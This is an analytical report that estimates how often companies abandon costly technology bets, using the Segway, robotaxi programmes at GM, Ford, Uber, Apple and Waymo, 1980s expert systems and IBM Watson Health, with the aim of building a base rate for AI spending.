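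Some of the famous supporters had doubts that the leaked proposal left out. Computerworld's book review, *Code Name Ginger by Steve Kemper*, recounts that Jobs alternated between wanting to be the largest investor and saying that the design "sucks". Jeff Bezos of Amazon and Andy Grove of Intel both told Time that they expected companies to buy the Segway but were less sure about consumers. Bezos wondered if there was any distance at which it would beat both walking and driving. That was a good question to ask before building a factory, but Kamen had made it hard to answer. Slate reports that his marketing staff couldn't test demand because they weren't allowed to tell anyone what the product was.

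The secrecy seems to have delayed other work too. Another review, Publishers Weekly's *Code Name Ginger*, says the project was well advanced before anyone thought about state regulators. Kemper also blamed Kamen's management. In a passage quoted in Semiconductor Digest's *All the world’s a stage for Kamen and the tempest around Segway* (2003), he wrote that Kamen did not know how to run a large manufacturer but was reluctant to give anyone else power.

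Slate writer Dan Kois was Kemper's literary agent at the time and concluded that he himself had accidentally leaked the proposal. He suspects that the hype ruined the Segway's chances. The hype may have done some damage, but the price and the lack of market research would have been problems anyway.

### What investors paid for, and what the company sold

By 2000 Kamen was spending about half a million dollars of his own money on the project each month. Kleiner Perkins then pledged $38 million for about 7.5% of the company, which implies a value of roughly $500 million before it had sold anything. Doerr expected the company to be worth $5 billion five years after launch. Jobs wanted to invest $60 million, but Kamen turned him down because he didn't want to give up that much control.

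Computerworld reported that Kamen raised a total of $90 million from Kleiner Perkins, the bank Credit Suisse First Boston and others. Time put the cost of development at more than $100 million. The figures are compatible because Kamen had also spent his own money.

The company planned for a mass market from the start. The table compares its plans with the results, using figures from Time, Slate, Publishers Weekly and *America at 10 M.P.H*, a 2004 New Atlantis article that draws on Kemper's book.

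| | Plan | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Factory output | 40,000 a month by the end of 2002 | About 10 a week, a year after launch |
| Units sold in the first year | 100,000 | About 6,000 |
| First-year revenue | $350 million | About $30 million |
| Consumer price | About $3,000 | $4,950 |

Accounts of the plan differ. Slate reports a planned output of 6,000 a week, or about 26,000 a month. Columbia CaseWorks, which publishes teaching cases for business schools, says that Kamen expected to sell several hundred thousand in the first year. The company missed all of these targets by a wide margin.

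The figure of 6,000 sales in the first year may be too high. It matches the roughly 6,000 machines that the US Consumer Product Safety Commission, CPSC (2003), recalled because riders could fall when the battery ran low. That recall notice came out in September 2003, some 18 months after the first deliveries. The revenue figure is almost exactly 6,000 times $4,950, so it could be an estimate based on the number of machines.

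Segway's second recall, announced in CPSC's *Segway Inc. Announces Recall to Repair Segway Personal Transporters* (2006), covered about 23,500 machines, which the trade magazine Mobility Management describes as every one sold up to then. By 2020 total sales had reached about 140,000, according to Fast Company's *Segway, the most hyped invention since the Macintosh, ends production*. By these totals, the company sold an average of about 5,800 machines a year between the two recalls and about 8,400 a year from then until 2020.

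Sales grew slowly for years after the press had written the Segway off. The New Atlantis argued in 2004 that the Segway was just beginning to catch on and that the early expectations had been unrealistic. It was clearly right about the expectations, since at the production rate Time reported, the factory could have built all 140,000 machines in three and a half months.

Doerr had defended the price by noting that the first personal computers cost $3,000 to $5,000. Computers became much cheaper as manufacturers sold more of them, but the Segway's price did not fall. The Sun Journal reported prices of about $4,000 to $5,500 in 2006, and Hypebeast's *The Segway PT Will No Longer Be Made* gives a starting price of $6,000 in 2020. Low sales and the design probably kept the cost of each machine high. Kamen's engineers had built it to medical-device standards, with custom parts and a backup motor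 and battery.

### Pavements, police and tour groups

The Segway was too slow for the road but faster than people on foot. Kamen wanted riders to use pavements, so the company had to persuade governments not to class it as a motor vehicle or a scooter. He told Time that if police officers and postal workers rode on pavements for a year, officials could hardly forbid everyone else.

His lobbyists did well, and dozens of American states and cities passed rules allowing Segways on pavements, according to Slate. San Francisco and Walt Disney World banned them. The bans got a lot of attention, but they can't explain most of the shortfall in sales, because few people bought Segways even where they were allowed.

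Kamen had always planned to sell to institutions first, at about $8,000 for a sturdier model, and to consumers later. The first customers included the US Postal Service, General Electric and the National Park Service. Grove thought postal and delivery companies alone could keep the factory busy for five years. Slate reports that the large orders never came. The police department in Manchester, New Hampshire, where Kamen's company was based, bought only four and found that mountain bikes were cheaper and lighter.

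Other police forces were more interested, and by 2006 the company had more than 150 police departments as customers. City tour operators and private security firms also bought Segways. Tony Ho, a Segway vice-president, told CNN in 2020 that "only police departments and tour groups could afford it".

Both products ended up with professional users. Google turned to businesses after consumers had rejected Glass, while Kamen's company began with institutions and never sold much beyond them. Professional buyers did not lead either product to the mass market, but they kept both on sale for years, which makes an early failure look like a late one in the records.

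### New owners and the end of production

The Segway company had gone through nine chief executives by 2009. That December Kamen sold it to Jimi Heselden, a British businessman, who died the following year after riding a Segway off a cliff. In April 2015 Ninebot, a rival based in Beijing, bought the company. A few months earlier Segway had accused Ninebot of copying its patented designs and asked the US authorities to block imports.

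Ninebot wanted the brand and the patents more than the original vehicle. It used them to sell cheaper machines, including small self-balancing scooters and electric kick scooters. Fast Company reports that the original Segway's share of the combined company's revenue fell from 5% to 1.5% in its last three years. Judy Cai, Segway's president, said the machine lasted so long that customers saw no reason to buy another.

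Morris (2020) reports in *The Segway rolls into the sunset* that production of the Segway ended on 15 July 2020 and 21 people lost their jobs. Ninebot dropped a minor product but kept the Segway company and name.

### The cheaper products that followed

Kamen was right that many people wanted a small electric vehicle for short trips in cities. In 2018 Segway-Ninebot supplied the first scooters to Bird and Lime, which rent them out by the ride, and by 2020 it claimed 70% of the world market for shared electric scooters. Slate's writer estimated that a Segway cost ten times as much as a scooter. People who rent scooters don't have to buy a vehicle.

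The kick scooter that took over Kamen's market, however, lacks his main invention, self-balancing. The rider balances it instead, which most people can learn quickly. Self-balancing survives in hoverboards and electric unicycles, as IEEE Spectrum's *The Segway Is Dead but Its Technology and Vision Lives On* notes. Google's new glasses have dropped the screen, much as the scooter dropped self-balancing. In both cases a cheaper product met much of the same need without the original's most expensive feature, so only part of the technology came back.

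The original backers didn't necessarily benefit. Kamen had sold his company more than eight years before the scooter boom. Google is selling the new glasses itself, but almost twelve years after it withdrew the Explorer Edition and after Meta had started selling its own.

The later success of scooters is good evidence that a failed product doesn't prove a technology useless, but not that the original spending will last. AI could likewise spread through the economy on cheaper models after companies halve their spending on data centres.

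### Whether the two cases belong in the reference class

The Segway came from Kamen's venture-backed start-up, which had no other business to cover its losses, whereas Meta could cover Reality Labs' losses with advertising revenue. By 2004 the press was reporting that Kamen's company had spent its start-up money and needed millions more. Its history is therefore a poor guide to how long a hyperscaler will fund a loss, though it may be more relevant to neoclouds and AI start-ups that rely on outside money.

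Glass came from a large, profitable company, but Google never published what it spent on the project, so it is unclear whether the spending was large enough to count as a bet.

Both sums were tiny compared with AI capex. Meta's capex forecast for 2026 works out at more than $350 million a day. At that rate, Meta would spend $100 million, roughly what the Segway cost to develop, in about seven hours, or around half a day after adjusting for inflation since 2001. If Glass cost ten times as much as the Segway, which is only a guess, Meta would spend that amount in about three days.

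There is a case for including bets as small as Google Glass and the Segway. Both a $5,000 scooter and a $50 billion data centre programme need enough customers who will pay a price that covers the cost, and small bets are far more numerous, so they provide more data. But size affects the decision to stop. Google could end Glass without upsetting its investors or writing off much equipment. A hyperscaler that stops building data centres has to break contracts and write down assets, and it may fear losing its main business to a competitor.

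The hazard rate also depends on when each bet is judged to have ended. Suppose the Segway bet ended in December 2009, when Kamen sold the company, and the Glass bet in January 2015, when Google gave up on the consumer market. Measured from the public announcements, that gives two endings in about 11 bet-years, a hazard rate of around 19% a year. If the bets instead lasted until Segway production ended in 2020 and Google stopped selling Glass in 2023, there were two endings in about 29 bet-years, or 7% a year. Neither figure estimates the risk for bets in general, since both products were chosen because they failed.

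A base rate for multibillion-dollar spending by hyperscalers should exclude Google Glass and the Segway, though a broader count of new technology products could include them alongside products that succeeded.

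## Self-driving cars at General Motors, Ford, Uber, Apple and Alphabet

Several rich companies set out to build robotaxis, cars that carry paying passengers without a driver. Google started work on self-driving cars in 2009, Apple in 2014, Uber in 2015, General Motors (GM) in 2016 and Ford in 2017. Apple, Uber, GM and Ford have since stopped. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has continued. Its robotaxi business, Waymo, was giving more than half a million paid rides a week in late 2026.

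The metaverse, Glass and the Segway had little in common, which makes it hard to tell why one lasted longer than another. The robotaxi companies made nearly the same bet at nearly the same time, faced the same technical problems, and dealt with many of the same regulators and investors, so it makes sense to compare how many quit with how many stayed.

### Uber pays Aurora to take over its unit

Uber's self-driving unit was called Advanced Technologies Group (ATG). Drivers take most of each fare, so the ride-hailing company had reason to want cars without them. In March 2018 one of ATG's test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and Uber took its cars off public roads for months. A year after the crash, Toyota and the parts maker Denso still invested $667 million in ATG, and SoftBank's Vision Fund invested $333 million, valuing the unit at $7.25 billion, according to Debevoise (2020),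 a law firm that advised Toyota.

Then the pandemic cut Uber's revenue. In December 2020 Uber agreed to sell ATG to Aurora, a self-driving start-up. AP (2020) described the sale as part of an effort to slim the company down. Uber got rid of its flying-taxi division the same week.

Uber received no cash for ATG. It invested $400 million in Aurora and received 26% of the company, or 40% including the stakes of ATG's employees and outside investors, according to Chapman and Hull's *Uber sells self-driving vehicle unit to Aurora* (2020). The deal valued Aurora at $10 billion. Tech Brew's *Uber Offloads Self-Driving and Flying Taxi Units* (2020) put ATG's value at about $4 billion, 45% less than in 2019. The real drop was probably closer to half, because the 40% stake was worth $4 billion and Uber had paid for $400 million of it in cash, which leaves $3.6 billion for ATG.

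Uber stopped paying to develop self-driving technology, but in 2025 it began offering Waymo's cars through its app in Austin and Atlanta.

### Ford and Volkswagen close Argo AI

In February 2017 Ford announced it would invest $1 billion in Argo AI, a start-up in Pittsburgh. Volkswagen became a second large owner after a deal announced in 2019. By July 2022 Argo had more than 2,000 workers, but it could not find new investors, according to Fortune (2022). That October its two owners closed it and offered jobs to many of its staff.

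Ford wrote off $2.7 billion, which pushed it to a net loss of $827 million for the quarter. But it was not short of money, with $3.6 billion of free cash flow in the same three months and nearly $50 billion in cash and available credit, according to MarketBeat's *Ford Motor Q3 2022 Earnings Call Transcript*. Ford had decided that Level 4 driving, in which a car needs no human backup within a set area, would take longer and cost more to make profitable. It moved the money to BlueCruise, its driver-assistance system. According to CUNY's journalism school, chief executive Jim Farley cited an estimate that the industry had already invested more than $100 billion. Farley said nobody had yet found a profitable business model at scale.

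Many investors agreed with Ford. Aurora's shares had fallen by about 80% that year, and Intel had just listed its self-driving business, Mobileye, at less than half the $50 billion valuation it had reportedly hoped for.

GM reached the opposite conclusion from Ford on much the same evidence. Lienert and White (2022) contrasted Ford's exit with GM's decision to "double down" on its own robotaxi company, Cruise. Cruise's quarterly loss grew from $349 million in the last quarter of 2021 to $534 million a year later, according to DBusiness' *GM Reports Nearly $10B in Income in 2022, $1.7B in Q4*.

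Volkswagen is harder to classify than Ford because it abandoned Argo but arguably only scaled back its bet on self-driving cars. It said it would pursue automated driving through other partners, and in the same month it announced a €2.4 billion investment in a Chinese joint venture for driver assistance and automated driving.

### Apple cancels a car it had never announced

Apple's project left much less of a public record. The company never announced a car, though chief executive Tim Cook said in 2017 that it was working on autonomous systems. In February 2024 Bloomberg reported that Apple had told about 2,000 employees it was ending the project and would move many of them to AI. The New York Times put the cost at more than $10 billion over a decade.

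Apple ended its car project without being forced to by an accident or a regulator, and its investors knew little about what they were funding. Apple had reportedly changed its mind several times about whether the car should drive itself, and had pushed the launch back to 2028. The project cost roughly $1 billion a year, about 1% of Apple's annual profit. Apple could have afforded to continue for decades, so its exit is a reason not to assume that a rich company will keep funding a bet.

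### GM and Cruise

GM bought control of Cruise in 2016 for $581 million, according to Silicon UK's *GM Kills Cruise Robotaxi Business, After Funding Is Pulled*. Rivard (2024) notes in *GM to Stop Robotaxi Development Work and Focus on Super Cruise* that GM had put more than $10 billion into Cruise by the end of 2024.

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and fled. The impact threw the victim into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her and dragged her along the road. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. Cruise stopped all its operations in the United States and later agreed to pay a $500,000 fine over its false account of the crash.

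The unit's losses appear in GM's *Form 10-K* for 2025. The last column compares them with the profit of GM's other divisions.

| Year | Cruise's adjusted loss | Loss as a share of the other divisions' profit |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $2.7 billion | 16% |
| 2024 | $1.7 billion | 10% |
| 2025 | $0.3 billion | 2% |

The adjusted losses exclude most of the cost of scaling back the robotaxi program. Cruise recorded charges of $529 million after the 2023 pause, $631 million when it shelved the Origin, a purpose-built robotaxi, in June 2024, and $522 million when GM ended its funding that December.

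GM gave little warning before giving up on Cruise. For more than a year after the pause, its executives said Cruise would soon be back on the streets and GM was committed to it (Mathews 2024). They had good reason to say so while they needed to keep staff and reassure regulators. Public statements of commitment are therefore weak evidence that a sponsor will stay, since a sponsor about to leave will often make them too.

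The accident probably contributed to GM's exit indirectly, by setting Cruise back a year that it could not make up. GM (2024) did not mention the accident when it announced the exit, citing instead the "considerable time and resources" needed to expand and an increasingly competitive market. But much of that competition came from Waymo, which had grown while Cruise's cars were off the road.

GM could have afforded to continue. Cruise's loss in 2023 was a smaller share of the profit from GM's other divisions than Reality Labs' loss was at Meta (26%). That year GM also agreed to buy back $10 billion of its own shares, about as much as it spent on Cruise in eight years. But GM has no controlling founder, so its managers had to justify Cruise to shareholders over other uses of the money in a way that Zuckerberg did not have to justify the metaverse. This may explain why GM stopped and Meta continued,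 but a comparison of two companies can't prove it.

GM expected the exit to save more than $1 billion a year. Cruise's reported loss fell by $1.4 billion in 2025, but that overstates the saving, because GM moved the engineers working on self-driving cars for private buyers into its North American division.

### Waymo's money, rides and trouble in 2026

Waymo began as Google's self-driving car project and became a separate company under Alphabet in 2016. Alphabet reports Waymo's results within a division called Other Bets, which has lost more than $3 billion every year since 2018. In the third quarter of 2026, the division lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million (Hong, 2026, *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*). Other Bets also includes several smaller companies, so Waymo's own loss was presumably lower.

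Investors have paid rising prices for shares in Waymo. In February 2026 it raised $16 billion at a valuation of $126 billion. In October it took out its first loan, borrowing $5 billion from a group led by PIMCO, Blackstone and Sixth Street (Browning, 2026, *Waymo secures $5bn loan to accelerate robotaxi expansion*). By early December it was in preliminary talks about a sale of employees' shares at a valuation of about $140 billion, according to CFi.CN's *Waymo估值升至1400亿美元 自动驾驶龙头获资本青睐* (2026).

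Lenders seem more cautious than shareholders. *'Complement our equity financing with debt'* (Dina, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the loan costs 5.25 percentage points more than the benchmark interest rate. On $5 billion, that adds about $260 million a year in interest. Cruise also shows how little a private valuation can mean. Investors valued it at more than $30 billion in 2021, and four years later GM bought out the remaining minority shareholders for what it called an insignificant amount.

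The growth in Waymo's rides is easier to check. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, has collected the weekly figures that Waymo and Alphabet announced:

| Date | Paid rides a week |
|---|---|
| April 2025 | 250,000 |
| February 2026 | More than 400,000 |
| March 2026 | 500,000 |
| November 2026 | "Over half a million" |

Waymo's rides doubled in 11 months, and then it published no higher figure for the next eight months. The business probably kept growing, but more slowly. FutureSearch estimates 550,000 to 700,000 rides a week, because Waymo's driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November and it opened in more cities, now serving 15 in the United States. Even the top of that range is well short of the million rides a week Waymo had targeted for the end of 2026.

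In *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, Hubbard (2026) found in state data that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in California in September, its busiest month there, but that its cars now drive nearly half of their miles without passengers. Those empty miles wear out cars and use electricity without earning a fare, so they directly affect whether Waymo can make a profit.

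The same data show that Waymo depends heavily on California, which accounted for about 357,000 rides a week in September, more than half of any plausible total. On 11 November the state's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from freeways after its cars had driven into construction zones. Waymo then stopped freeway rides everywhere (Popa, 2026, *California bans Waymo from freeways after work zone incursions*). About a week later it filed safety recalls covering 4,488 vehicles.

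Cruise lost its California permits in 2023 and never recovered. Waymo is in a better position because it can still carry passengers on ordinary streets, and the talks about a $140 billion valuation came after the restriction. The restriction will certainly make Waymo's expansion harder, but it is too early to tell whether it will do lasting harm. According to Eastmoney's *Waymo拟利用50亿美元融资将自动驾驶车队规模扩至原来五倍* (2026), which cites Semafor, Waymo planned to have 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year later. It had about 4,500 in November, so it will almost certainly miss the 2026 target.

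### Why Alphabet stayed

Alphabet could afford Waymo more easily than GM could afford Cruise. Alphabet's chief executive, Pichai, said in *Q4 earnings call* that its annual revenue passed $400 billion in 2025. In 2024 Other Bets, the segment that includes Waymo, lost about $4.4 billion, roughly 4% of what the rest of Alphabet earned, while Cruise lost 10% of what GM's other divisions earned. But Apple could afford its car project even more easily and cancelled it anyway, so being able to afford a bet does not give a company a reason to keep it.

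Outside investors are another part of the explanation. Since 2020 they have shared Waymo's costs, and the price they pay gives Alphabet's shareholders some reason to think the spending is creating value. Uber's ATG and Cruise also had outside investors, and Argo had two large owners, but only Waymo kept finding new ones. Argo looked for new investors in 2022 and failed. GM bought out SoftBank's stake in Cruise the same year and by the end owned about 90% of the company, so it bore nearly all the losses. Alphabet has spread its risk less widely than headlines about Waymo's funding suggest. According to press reports before the February round, Alphabet would supply most of the $16 billion itself.

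New investors presumably came because they could see progress. Waymo sells rides, and El Español's *Waymo suma 50 millones de millas autónomas cada trimestre* (2026) reports that its cars drive about 50 million driverless miles a quarter. Apple never carried a paying passenger. Cruise did, but the accident made its record much less convincing as evidence of progress.

Measurable progress probably best explains why Alphabet has kept funding self-driving cars since about 2023, but it can't explain the decade before that. Google worked on self-driving cars for eleven years before it opened a fully driverless service to the general public, in Phoenix in 2020. During those years Alphabet had high profits and two founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, who held a majority of the votes, much as Zuckerberg does at Meta. But concentrated voting power doesn't reliably keep a project going, since Ford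 closed Argo even though the Ford family holds 40% of the company's votes.

Waymo could also use AI research that Alphabet was paying for anyway. In March 2026, Alphabet's finance chief described that research as a foundation for all of the company's businesses, including Waymo. A carmaker had to build most of that expertise from nothing, and would have had fewer other uses for it if robotaxis failed.

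Hindsight may make these outcomes look more predictable than they were. In late 2022, Cruise was already charging for driverless rides in San Francisco and GM was raising its spending. An analyst at the time would have struggled to say why Waymo would last and Cruise would not.

### What share of the sponsors quit

Four of the five companies in the opening paragraph gave up, which is 80%. But people remember GM, Ford, Uber and Apple in this connection largely because they quit, so a fair count also needs the companies that are still going:

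- **Amazon** bought the robotaxi start-up Zoox in 2020. Zoox opened its service to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025.
- **Tesla** began offering robotaxi rides in Austin in June 2025, at first with an employee in each car. After GM's exit it was the only specialist carmaker left in the race, by Mathews's account, and it has sped up its expansion in 2026.
- **Baidu**, the Chinese search company, said in late 2025 that its Apollo Go service was giving 250,000 driverless rides a week, as many as Waymo had reported that April.
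- **Pony.ai** and **WeRide**, two Chinese specialists, both listed their shares in New York in late 2024.

A strict list of robotaxi sponsors includes only companies that publicly announced a programme and had another main business to fall back on. Eight companies qualify: Uber, Ford, Volkswagen, GM, Alphabet, Amazon, Tesla and Baidu. The list excludes Apple because it never announced its car. It also excludes Pony.ai and WeRide because they have no other business to concentrate on if they give up robotaxis, although they can still go bankrupt. A looser list includes all three.

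| List | Sponsors | Quit, counting Volkswagen | Quit, not counting Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five best-known companies | 5 | Not on this list | 4 (80%) |
| Strict list | 8 | 4 (50%) | 3 (38%) |
| Loose list | 11 | 5 (45%) | 4 (36%) |

The abandonment rate roughly halves when the list includes the companies that stayed. It also depends heavily on individual cases. Adding Lyft, which sold its smaller self-driving unit to a Toyota subsidiary in 2021, would raise the strict figure from 50% to 56%. The loose figure is probably too low because it includes Pony.ai and WeRide, which are well known for having survived. Drive.ai, a start-up that Apple bought in 2019 as it was about to close, belongs on the list just as much.

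The share of companies that quit depends even more on how the bet is defined than on which companies are counted. These figures are for a bet on robotaxis. If the bet was on self-driving technology in general, GM, Ford and Volkswagen only scaled back, since all three kept paying for automated driving in the cars they sell. Uber would then be the only one of the eight to have quit, a rate of 13%, and even Uber kept a one-quarter stake in Aurora.

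The robotaxi definition is more useful because it fits what the companies promised and what they spent most of the money on. The eight sponsors on the strict list ran their bets for a total of about 66 years, counting from each public announcement to the date the company quit or December 2026. Four of them quit, which gives a hazard rate of 6% a year and implies that about 73% of such bets survive five years. But all four exits came between December 2020 and December 2024, so the risk was well above 6% in those years and below it in the others. The eight companies were also reacting to the same events, so they provide much less evidence than eight independent cases would.

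### One company's exit and an industry's retreat

Most of the American and German sponsors of self-driving cars gave up on them. Of the eight sponsors with another main business, five gave up, including Apple, and Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla remain. By the end of 2024, someone who had followed only these exits might have concluded that the industry was giving up on driverless cars.

Spending had shifted to other companies. GM, Apple and Ford together spent about $23 billion on their programmes over roughly a decade, while Waymo raised $21 billion in 2026 alone, including a loan. Waymo hasn't spent most of that yet, and companies don't report their self-driving costs in a common form, so the industry's yearly total is uncertain. But Other Bets, the Alphabet segment that includes Waymo, is now losing about $8 billion a year, three times Cruise's loss in its worst recent year.

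Total spending may well have fallen before it recovered. Argo's funding ended in 2022, and Cruise's loss shrank by $1 billion in 2024. A forecaster could have been right to predict a temporary dip, but would have been wrong to predict that the industry would abandon robotaxis.

Some of the exits probably helped the companies that stayed. When Argo and Cruise closed, their experienced engineers needed new jobs, and Waymo had fewer rivals competing for passengers and investors. GM cited tougher competition as one reason for leaving, so one company's success can push others out. Companies can therefore abandon a technology at a high rate while investment in it rises.

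The recovery depends on fewer sponsors than the original boom did. When Ford left in 2022, GM, Alphabet, Amazon and Tesla were all still spending. If Alphabet stopped funding Waymo now, most of the known Western spending on robotaxis would probably end, unless outside investors took over.

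## Expert systems and IBM Watson Health, two earlier retreats from AI

The robotaxi companies were betting on one use of AI. In the 1980s companies and governments bet more broadly on expert systems, programs that imitated the decisions of skilled professionals. Most of those companies and governments had lost interest by the early 1990s. In the 2010s IBM spent about $4 billion buying companies for Watson Health, its medical AI business, and in 2022 it sold much of what it had bought. The technology in both bets resembles the technology companies are spending on now, but both bets were far smaller than current AI spending.

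### How an expert system worked

An expert system applies hand-written rules to the facts of a case. Phillips (1999), in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, gives the example of a financial planner who types in a client's salary, wealth and attitude to risk. The program applies its rules about when to buy each kind of investment, then lists securities for the client. One rule might be that a client near retirement who dislikes risk should hold mostly bonds.

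Specialists called knowledge engineers interviewed experts, drafted the rules and ran the program on test cases. When it made a mistake, they traced the rules responsible and asked the expert what to change. According to *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM, Edward Feigenbaum, the Stanford professor who did most to promote expert systems, maintained that a few hundred well-chosen rules could match a professional's decisions. A company could therefore hope to record a scarce expert's knowledge once and use it everywhere.

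Senator (2026) estimates in *Implications for AI Research* that investment in expert systems was about $1 billion in 1985 alone. General Electric, General Motors and IBM built systems for their own use. Start-ups sold "shells", software that applied rules the customer had to supply.

### What XCON saved and what it cost to maintain

The best-known expert system was XCON, a Carnegie Mellon University program used by Digital Equipment Corporation (DEC), a computer maker. DEC's customers chose from a wide range of components, and some orders included incompatible parts or left out essential ones. Before XCON, staff had to check the orders by hand, which held up production. The program checked them and worked out where each part went in the cabinet. DEC said that XCON and a related system saved it more than $40 million a year.

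The version of XCON that DEC received in 1980 had about 750 rules and could handle many orders, but was not yet dependable. In *R1 And Beyond*, an account from inside DEC, Polit says the engineers assigned to XCON needed about a year and a lot of help from Carnegie Mellon before they could maintain it themselves. By the mid-1980s it had 2,500 rules, and DEC had set up a 14-week course, followed by a nine-month apprenticeship, to train people to maintain such systems. Polit thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

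XCON needed constant maintenance because DEC kept changing its products. Wright (1993) cites a DEC estimate that 40–50% of XCON's product knowledge changed each year, and says the system may have had as many as 6,000 rules. If 6,000 rules changed at that rate, DEC's staff would have had to rewrite ten to twelve of them every working day. By 1989, DEC had 59 technical staff maintaining its expert systems.

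XCON was probably still worth having. If each of those 59 people cost DEC $150,000 a year, a high guess for 1989, maintenance came to about $9 million. DEC had a reason to exaggerate the savings it claimed, because it also sold computers for AI work, but maintenance would have cancelled them out only if DEC had overstated them more than fourfold.

Few other buyers had a problem big enough to justify dozens of specialists. Many bought an empty shell and then found they had to hire people to fill it and keep it up to date, at a time when a shortage of AI specialists had pushed up pay. The software was also usually written in Lisp, a programming language that few corporate computing departments used, so buyers struggled to connect it to their databases. Phillips concludes that very few of the expert systems built in the 1980s went into regular use.

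In 1986, forecasts of the AI market in 1990 ranged from $2 billion to $12 billion, with the highest coming from the consultancy Arthur D. Little. Actual revenue was about $400 million, though Phillips warns that published figures for the industry varied widely. By May 1988, the head of Arthur D. Little's AI programme had said in a news article, reprinted in Horton (1988), *Re: Symbolics stock*, that people had "vastly underrated" the training needed to use the technology.

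### The collapse of the market for Lisp computers

Lisp programs ran slowly on the ordinary computers of the 1970s, so researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology designed a machine specifically to run them. Symbolics and Lisp Machines Inc. started selling versions of it in the early 1980s, and Texas Instruments and Xerox later joined them. The market reached about $200 million in 1986.

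Lisp Machines Inc. filed for bankruptcy in April 1987. Symbolics, which had 58% of the market, lasted longer, but its machine sales fell 45% in two years. The revenue figures below come from *Symbolics, Inc.* by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues.

| Symbolics' fiscal year | Products | Services | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | $101.6 million | $12.6 million | $114.2 million |
| 1987 | $82.1 million | $21.6 million | $103.7 million |
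| 1988 | $55.6 million | $25.5 million | $81.1 million |

Xerox shut down its AI spin-off in 1989, Texas Instruments dropped its Lisp computers in 1991, and Symbolics filed for bankruptcy in 1993.

Disappointment with expert systems explains only part of the fall in Lisp machine sales. General-purpose workstations from companies such as Sun could also run Lisp. They were less productive for Lisp programmers but cost about half as much. Symbolics cut its price from $140,000 to $40,000 in six years and still lost customers. A company could stop buying Lisp machines and keep its AI project, so the fall in sales exaggerates the retreat from AI. Lisp machine makers also depended heavily on projects funded by DARPA, the US military's research agency, which began cutting its AI research in the late 1980s.

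### Strategic Computing and the term "AI winter"

DARPA started the Strategic Computing Initiative in 1983 and promised Congress that it would have direct military uses. The agency assumed that existing AI methods would work at full scale once computers were fast enough. Histories of the programme usually put its cost at about $1 billion over ten years, including research on chips and supercomputers as well as AI.

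At the end of 1987 DARPA gave up on one of the programme's main projects, a land vehicle that could drive itself. It scaled back the wider programme rather than abandoning it. Wikipedia dates the end of new AI spending under the programme to 1988. DARPA then moved its computing research towards high-speed numerical calculation. The technology was not the only reason, since the Reagan administration was cutting budgets and some of the work, such as speech recognition, had gone well. Carnegie Mellon's share of the vehicle research also became a foundation for later self-driving cars.

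Drew McDermott, a Yale professor, had described something like this at an AI conference in 1984. In McDermott's worst case, Strategic Computing would collapse, every start-up would fail, and researchers would rename their projects because nobody would fund anything connected with AI. McDermott thought this unlikely but said some people were already calling it the "AI winter", after the nuclear winter that scientists feared would follow a nuclear war. The term now means a period when funding for AI and interest in it fall sharply.

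Phillips found in 1999 that most of the AI companies she had profiled survived in some form, often as a small business or part of a larger one. Communications of the ACM therefore goes too far in saying that events followed McDermott's scenario "just as described".

### Japan's Fifth Generation project

Fear of Japan had helped win American politicians' support for AI spending. In 1982 Japan's trade ministry began the Fifth Generation project, a ten-year effort to build computers that would reason by formal logic, using many processors at once. It cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, according to *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993).

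The New York Times reported in June 1992 that Japan's Fifth Generation project had missed many of its goals and had not produced technology that the country's computer industry wanted (reprinted in Watkins, *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*). The government offered the project's software free to anyone, including foreigners. The project had also trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

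The German computer scientist Wolfgang Bibel judged the research much more favorably. In *Evaluation Report on the FGCS Project*, Bibel (1992) called the project an "outstanding success" because it had shown that logic could guide the design of both machines and software, and that parallel processing brought large gains in speed. He put its economic impact so far at "probably close to zero", but expected more in the long run. He had known the project's leaders since 1979 and shared their vision, so his admission about the economics is stronger evidence than his praise.

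Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, reply that the government had wanted basic research and never aimed at commercial results. That defence is reasonable, but it makes the project less useful for forecasting corporate spending. The project also wasn't abandoned, since Japan funded it for the full ten years.

### Watson Health and the MD Anderson project

IBM's Watson computer beat two champions at the television quiz Jeopardy! in 2011. IBM then looked for ways to sell the technology, and in 2015 it set up Watson Health. It bought Merge Healthcare, which made medical imaging software, for about $1 billion, and Truven Health Analytics, which sold health data, for $2.6 billion. It also bought two smaller companies, Phytel and Explorys, for undisclosed prices. The usual estimate for all four combined is about $4 billion.

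One of Watson's best-known medical projects had already begun in 2012, when the MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston, part of the University of Texas, started working with IBM on a program called the Oncology Expert Advisor. The program was meant to read patients' records, starting with those of leukaemia patients, then suggest treatments and match patients with clinical trials. MD Anderson put the project on hold in late 2016, when doctors there were still not using the program to treat patients.

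The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017) reports that the university's auditors found the project had cost $62.1 million and had skirted the rules for awarding contracts. The program also didn't work with the hospital's new patient records system, so doctors couldn't use it with current patients, according to Open Minds' *University Of Texas Ends Cancer Collaboration Project With IBM*. This Week Health's *Big Data Bust* adds that the project kept expanding but covered only a few cancers, and that it ended while MD Anderson was short of money and cutting jobs.

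The auditors did not assess the program's scientific or medical performance, so the audit does not prove that Watson gave bad medical advice, although it is often read that way. *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that IBM called the pilot a success and said MD Anderson could probably have taken it further. IBM had an obvious interest in saying so. Even if IBM was right, MD Anderson had spent $62.1 million on a tool that its doctors couldn't use in their daily work.

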